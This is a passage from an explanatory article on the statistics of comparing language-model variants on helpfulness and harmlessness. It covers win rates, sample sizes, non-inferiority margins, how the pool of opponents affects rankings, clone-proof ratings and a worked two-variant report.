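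Variant N has to pass the helpfulness and harmlessness tests separately. Win rates of 65% on helpfulness and 45% on harmlessness average 55%, even though N loses on harmlessness. Requiring N to pass both tests doesn't mean each needs a stricter significance threshold, because if N is no better on harmlessness, we would wrongly conclude that it is better on both criteria only if the harmlessness test gave a false positive, however helpful N is.

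### How many comparisons the direct test needs

When two variants are nearly even, a win rate based on n independent decisive verdicts has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. A test at the 5% level declares a winner when the observed win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. For the test to succeed in 80% of evaluations (80% power), the true win rate has to be 2.8 standard errors from one half (1.96 + 0.84). If the true win rate is 55%, then 0.05 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so the test needs about 784 verdicts.

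| True win rate in decisive verdicts | Decisive verdicts needed | Prompts needed if 44% of verdicts are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 350 |
| 55% | 784 | 1,400 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 8,750 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 35,000 |

The last column uses the tie rate between versions of one model on Arena. Counting ties as half wins still requires the extra comparisons, because it shrinks the lead as well as the noise.

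With 200 decisive verdicts, a team has only a 29% chance of detecting a true 55% win rate. When it succeeds, the observed win rate is at least 57%, so statistically significant leads from small evaluations tend to be exaggerated.

N is less likely to pass tests on both criteria than a test on just one. If N truly wins 55% on both and the team collects 784 decisive verdicts for each, each test has 80% power. The chance of passing both is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, if the results are independent, and between 60% and 80% if they are not. Failing the joint test is therefore weak evidence that N isn't better on both. With independent results, an 80% chance of passing both takes about 1,030 decisive verdicts per criterion.

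### Repeated prompts and repeated tries

These numbers hold only if the verdicts are independent. A team that collects four answers from each variant on each of 200 prompts gets 800 verdicts, but verdicts on the same prompt tend to agree. With m verdicts per prompt and a correlation of r between them, the effective number of verdicts is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. For m = 4 and r = 0.3, the 800 verdicts are equivalent to about 421 independent ones.

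Reusing answers can inflate the count far more. Sood formed 111,400 pairs from 480 graded answers and warned that ordinary confidence intervals would make the results look too precise. A team can avoid this by resampling whole prompts, keeping all the verdicts on each prompt together.

Adding more prompts doesn't correct a judge's bias either. Sood proposes having a trusted judge label a small share of the comparisons, then using those labels to convert the cheaper judge's verdicts into calibrated win probabilities. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in that conversion.

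Choosing the best of many variants also produces false winners. If ten new variants are all exactly as good as O, and each gets 200 independent decisive verdicts against it, the highest win rate among them will average about 55%. With a test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one significantly beats O is about 22%.

Requiring success on both criteria doesn't always prevent a false winner. If all ten variants are much more helpful than O and equally harmless, they all pass the helpfulness test, and there is still a 22% chance of a false winner on harmlessness. The simplest remedy is to pick the winner on one set of prompts and test it on a fresh set. A team that wants to test all ten on the same prompts could use a threshold ten times stricter, but it would need about 1,330 decisive verdicts per variant instead of 784 to detect a 55% win rate.

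The team should also fix the number of prompts in advance. If it tests two equally good variants after each of ten equal-sized batches and stops at the first significant result, it will declare a winner about 19% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single test.

### "No worse" needs a margin

A Pareto improvement can also be a win on one criterion with no loss on the other. Teams often support the claim of no loss by reporting "no significant difference", which is poor evidence. If N truly wins only 45% of harmlessness comparisons, a test on 200 decisive verdicts will miss the loss about 71% of the time, and a smaller test will miss it more often.

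A team therefore has to decide beforehand how large a loss it will accept, then show that the actual loss is smaller. If the lowest acceptable win rate is 45%, N passes when its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 45%. If the two variants are exactly equal, giving N an 80% chance of passing takes about 784 decisive verdicts, or 4,900 with a stricter limit of 48%.

The limit should apply to the comparison with the variant people now use, because small losses add up over successive versions. Even a tight limit on the win rate doesn't restrict the number of dangerous answers, so harmlessness also needs an absolute measure.

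### Testing whether the order depends on the pool

A direct comparison settles the order of two variants, but teams will keep publishing plots with ten or twenty. The error bars on such a plot usually come from resampling prompts or votes. They show how much the scores would vary if the same models answered new prompts, but not how much the scores would change with other opponents.

Resampling the opponents as well wouldn't measure this properly, because a team's saved checkpoints are not a random sample from any population that matters.

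The team can instead publish the win matrix for each criterion and show how the order responds to changes in the pool. Suppose the pool contains O, N, three checkpoints of recipe F, and two other variants, G and H. N wins 56% of direct comparisons with O on helpfulness and 51% on harmlessness. The table gives N's win rate minus O's in each matchup, in percentage points:

| Matchup | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
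|---|---|---|
| Against each other | +12 | +2 |
| Against each of the three F checkpoints | +2 | +4 |
| Against G | −4 | −5 |
| Against H | −3 | −2 |
| Total, counting F three times | +11 | +7 |
| Round-robin lead (total divided by 6) | +1.8 | +1.2 |

N scores higher than O on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which puts it above and to the right of O on a tradeoff plot. When any single opponent is left out, N still leads by 1.8 to 3.0 points on helpfulness and 0.6 to 2.4 on harmlessness. But leaving out all three F checkpoints together puts O ahead on harmlessness by 1.7 points. Removing one of several near-copies has little effect because the others remain, so a team should leave out whole families as well as single opponents.

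Next, the team can count each recipe once, no matter how many checkpoints it has. When F's three checkpoints together count as one opponent, N still leads by about 1.8 points on helpfulness, but O leads by 0.3 on harmlessness. N therefore leads on harmlessness in the plot because the team saved three checkpoints of F instead of one.

Based on the totals, adding one opponent could also change which variant leads. O would take the lead on harmlessness if it did more than 7 points better than N against the new model, and on helpfulness if it did more than 11 points better.

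Chance also affects these recalculated leads, so the team should repeat the whole analysis on resampled prompts. Where votes are uneven, it also needs to separate the effect of an opponent from the effect of having less data, as Fleisig and colleagues did with random removals. In their analysis of model families, the presence of the Claude models moved 12 other models down and 10 up.

Many rankings will stay the same, as nearly all did when Bakshi and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for family effects. A large gap on a plot will usually remain when a team leaves out opponents, and the team can then report the numbers that show this.

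### Rankings that depend on a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they could remove to change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores, dropped the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm the change:

| Data | Votes dropped to change the leader | Share of all votes |
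|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.171% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.253% |
| MT-Bench, language-model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

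In the first row, GPT-4-0125-preview ranked first and GPT-4-1106-preview second. They swap places if two votes are removed, both losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). Neither vote compared the two GPT-4 versions with each other.

This is a worst case, since the team searched for the most damaging votes. It shows that the two versions were practically tied, not that a typical new sample of votes would overturn a clear lead. A direct result with adequate data is much harder to overturn. If N wins 431 of 784 decisive verdicts, someone would have to drop 79 of its wins, about 10% of the verdicts, to put O ahead. Dropping about 24 of N's wins would make its lead no longer significant.

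Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's stability to its expert raters and 80 carefully written questions, though a larger gap between its top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, could also explain it. They found no consistent difference in stability between human and language-model judges.

Their method also helps find odd verdicts. When they showed the two decisive Arena votes to GPT-5.1, it classified both as atypical preferences. A team can check its own most influential verdicts in the same way, but it shouldn't delete them just because they count against the variant it prefers.

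### One strength per model, or one win rate per pair

The strongest evidence for basing Pareto claims on direct win rates comes from research on optimization algorithms, programs that search for better and better solutions to a problem. Some find a decent solution quickly, while others start slowly and end up ahead. In *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026) treat each time limit as a criterion. They say that algorithm A dominates algorithm B if A wins more than half of their direct comparisons at every time limit. Their Pareto set contains every algorithm that no other dominates.

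An algorithm that dominates another in this sense also wins more than half of comparisons under any weighting of the time limits. Similarly, if variant N wins more than half of comparisons on both helpfulness and harmlessness, it also wins more than half when the team picks the criterion at random, whatever the odds of picking each.

The method adds problems in batches and keeps testing until it can discard an algorithm or settle each remaining pair. It accepts a statement when the statement's estimated probability reaches 99%, and it treats win rates between 45% and 55% as practically equal. Discarding an algorithm requires 99% confidence that a rival beats it at every time limit. If the rival wins all eight of eight problems at each of 30 limits, confidence is about 99.8% at each limit but only 94.3% for all 30. With two criteria instead of 30 limits, the joint confidence would be 99.6%.

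To test the method, they recorded 12 algorithms on 5,000 problems in each of seven benchmarks, so they could calculate the true win rates exactly. They ran the procedure 140 times with each of several statistical models. If a model makes 1,000 statements with 99% confidence, about 10 should be false. The first two columns of numbers divide the actual number of false statements by the number implied in this way, so a figure above 1 means overconfidence:

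| Statistical model | False claims of a lead | False claims of near-equality | Algorithms wrongly discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate win rate for each pair | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 1.36 | 4.57 | 0 |
| Plackett-Luce | 4.09 | 20.55 | 11 |

Plackett-Luce extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings and also gives each competitor a single strength. Most of its false claims of a lead arose because that assumption fit poorly. Wurth and colleagues' figure for false claims fell from 4.09 to 1.28 when they scored the claims against the strengths the model would reach with unlimited data instead of the true win rates. For Bradley-Terry, it fell from 1.36 to 1.09.

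Plackett-Luce made one mistake that closely resembles a false Pareto improvement. An algorithm called hsa beat another, m-xnes, at every time limit except the shortest, where hsa won 49.1% of comparisons. Plackett-Luce estimated that win rate at 52% to 55%, which made hsa look better at every time limit, and it wrongly discarded m-xnes in 10 of 20 runs.

Bradley-Terry did much less harm. It never wrongly discarded an algorithm, and every set it returned was correct within the five-point margin. Modeling each pair separately can still produce overconfident results. One such model made 4.76 times as many false claims of a lead as its confidence implied, because its rules treated a lead as completely certain too early, after as little as one win and seven ties.

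The definition of dominance, the stated margin and the joint test also apply to language models, with prompts in place of problems. Forcing results onto one scale can create false dominance there too, by the same mechanism. The sizes of the errors may differ, because they depend on how badly one scale fits the competitors. Unlike a computer comparing two numerical solutions, a judge of helpfulness can be biased, and no statistical model of the win rates would reveal that bias.

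Their results also show why one sample size doesn't suit every pair. A fixed design of 1,000 problems would have left at least one pair unsettled in 228 of 480 runs with four of the models. Most pairs needed far fewer problems, but a few near-ties needed many more.

### Why every win rate needs a named opponent

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that win rate is the only evaluation of a model that preference data alone can support. They require that, when there is one prompt and each side has one fixed answer, the score rise with the chance that the judge prefers the model's answer. When there are many prompts and answers, the score must weight each in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only a win rate against a chosen opponent, or an average of some increasing function of the preference probabilities, meets both conditions.

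This supports reporting win rates, but not round-robin win rates in particular. In a round robin, the opponent is drawn at random from the pool, so changing the pool changes the opponent. Zhang and Ranganath show that if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the same model has the highest win rate against every possible opponent. Without that assumption, the best model can depend on the opponent.

The function of the win probability that is averaged across prompts can also change which variant ranks higher. Suppose one variant has a 60% chance of beating the baseline on every prompt, while another has a 95% chance on half the prompts and 20% on the rest. The first has the higher plain win rate, 60% to 57.5%, but the second has the higher average log-odds, 0.78 to 0.41. A plain win rate is easier to interpret, and a team should choose it before seeing the results.

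The theorem also applies only to preference data. A team that has labels for which answers are dangerous should use them too.

### Outside opponents and absolute measures

A team with many variants could compare each one with the same outside opponents, such as five released models that its users might otherwise choose. Adding another variant then doesn't change the existing scores, and using several opponents makes the scores depend less on any one of them. The team should save the opponents' answers, because a developer may change or retire a hosted model.

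Testing ten variants against five outside opponents on 1,000 prompts takes 50,000 comparisons per criterion, while testing O directly against N takes 1,000. The result is still an average, so N could have a higher win rate than O against the outside opponents and still lose to O head to head. The opponent set also becomes less useful as the variants improve and start beating every opponent on nearly every prompt.

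A team can also measure absolute error rates, such as the share of answers that contain dangerous instructions or the share of harmless requests that a variant refuses. These rates can show whether a variant meets a safety limit, but serious failures are often rare, so measuring them takes many prompts. Detecting a fall in harmful answers from 2% to 1% with 80% power takes about 2,300 prompts for each variant if the samples are independent. If a variant gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts, its true rate could still be about 1%.

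Graded scores use more of the information in each answer, but they may not separate similar variants. Sood compared a base model's grades with those of three other systems on the same prompts. The judge gave equal grades in 12 of 14 comparisons with a clone of the base model, but in only 2 of 20 with a deliberately unhelpful system. Ties are reasonable for a clone, but a team looking for a small improvement needs a judge that can detect it.

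### Ratings that clones cannot change

Some rating methods automatically stop clones from gaining extra weight. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced Nash averaging, which treats the win matrix as a game between two players. Each player secretly picks a model, or a random mix of models, and tries to beat the other's pick. At the Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching to another mix. Each model's rating is its average result against the equilibrium mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most evenly spread one.

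In the earlier pool of A, B, C and D, A beats every other model, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on A. Each model's rating is then its win rate against A: 50% for A, 45% for B, 40% for C and 10% for D. Adding ten copies of C put B ahead in the round robin but doesn't change these ratings. In the cycle among X, Y and Z, each model gets a third of the weight, and a clone of Z would share Z's third.

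Clone-proof ratings can still depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose a new model, E, beats A in 60% of comparisons, B in 52%, and C and D in more than 52%. All the weight moves to E, so B now rates above A, 48% to 40%, even though A still beats B head to head.

Small errors can also change the ratings a lot when two models are nearly level. Suppose E is not in the pool and A beats B in 51% of comparisons instead of 55%. If sampling error lowered the observed figure to 49%, all the weight would move from A to B, and C's rating would drop from 40% to 25%. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* acknowledges that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, and says it probably works best with a diverse set of competitors, which a pool of similar variants is not.

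*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that when the method also weights tasks, it may base the ratings on just a few of them. Because copies of a task add no weight, a team can't make common or important tasks count for more. For a chatbot, a kind of request that makes up half of real use should usually count more than a rare one.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends the approach to games with more than two players. It gets clone-proof ratings from a different kind of equilibrium, which linear programming can find efficiently. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also gets clone-proof ratings, by changing the rule that selects one equilibrium among many. These methods are useful when a pool contains unknown duplicates. A team that knows which checkpoints came from which run can group them itself, which makes the result easier for readers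 to check.

### Worst-case winners and divided users

To handle several criteria, Bhatia and colleagues look for the mix of options with the best worst-case result. Zhang and colleagues turned that idea into a training method, PROSPER, in *Back to Blackwell*. For each prompt, PROSPER finds the criterion on which the model does worst and trains the model to improve on it. The model is compared with a hypothetical difficult opponent, which is penalized for straying far from a reference model, since otherwise every model might look bad. A best worst-case solution exists even when preferences on each criterion form cycles.

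PROSPER was used to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a larger Qwen model as judge. The method needs a reference model and many judge calls, including five for each rating. On 500 new prompts, the judge preferred the trained model to the original about three quarters of the time, averaged over each prompt's checklist. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 37.1 to 55.4, while its average on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following fell from 72.6 to 71.7. These results show that PROSPER trains strong models, but not that the trained model beats the original on every criterion, because the win rate averages over the checklist.

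A team can use the worst-case idea without the training method by reporting each variant's lowest win rate across all opponents and criteria. If the true value of that rate is above 50%, the variant beats every other model in the pool head-to-head on every criterion. But the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually below the true minimum. If a variant faced nine opponents exactly as good as itself on two criteria, with 200 independent decisive verdicts per opponent on each criterion, its lowest measured win rate would average about 44% by chance.

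Even a perfectly measured win matrix may not show which users prefer which models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. In one population, 60% of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A second population has the same win rate for every pair, but everyone's favorite is a, b or c. A list of those three satisfies everyone in the second population but gives 40% of the first only their three least favorite models.

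They propose that, for a list of k models, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same unlisted model to every model on the list. In simulations based on Arena's prompt categories, the top four and top five models by Bradley-Terry score sometimes failed this standard, while the new method's lists always met it. The method's mathematical guarantee is much weaker. It limits that share of users to about 16/k, which is no limit for lists of 16 or fewer models.

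The method has to ask each user for several comparisons and choose them as it goes, so a team can't apply it to votes it has already collected. It is also meant for choosing a list of models, which a team deciding between O and N doesn't need. That team can learn much of what it wants to know by reporting the direct win rate separately for each user group and kind of prompt.

### A worked report for two variants

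Here is how a team could report the earlier comparison of O and N. It used 1,000 new prompts for each criterion and one answer per variant. Before looking at the results, it decided that N had to beat O on helpfulness, win at least 48% on harmlessness, and raise neither failure rate by more than one percentage point. Brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, and leads are in percentage points:

| Result | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
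|---|---|---|
| N's wins, ties and losses against O | 480, 160, 360 | 270, 480, 250 |
| N's direct win rate | 56.0% (53.2% to 58.8%) | 51.0% (48.8% to 53.2%) |
| Required win rate | above 50% | above 48% |
| N's round-robin lead | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| Lead without any one opponent | +1.8 to +3.0 | +0.6 to +2.4 |
| Lead without recipe F | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| Lead counting recipe F once | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Failure measured | refuses a harmless request | gives a harmful answer |
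| Failure rate, O and N | 6.0%, 4.8% | 2.4%, 1.9% |
| Change in failure rate, in points | −1.2 (−2.9 to +0.5) | −0.5 (−1.5 to +0.5) |

The intervals for the failure rates take into account that both variants answered the same prompts. On helpfulness, N failed on 30 prompts where O did not, and O failed on 42 where N did not. On harmlessness, the numbers were 11 and 16.

The team can claim that N is more helpful than O and, within the margins it set, no worse on harmlessness. That is a Pareto improvement if readers accept a harmlessness win rate as low as 48% as "no worse". The evidence doesn't show that N is better on both criteria, even though N is above and to the right of O on the plot. If N's true harmlessness win rate is 51% and ties stay this common, the team would need about 10,200 prompts for an 80% chance of confirming that lead.
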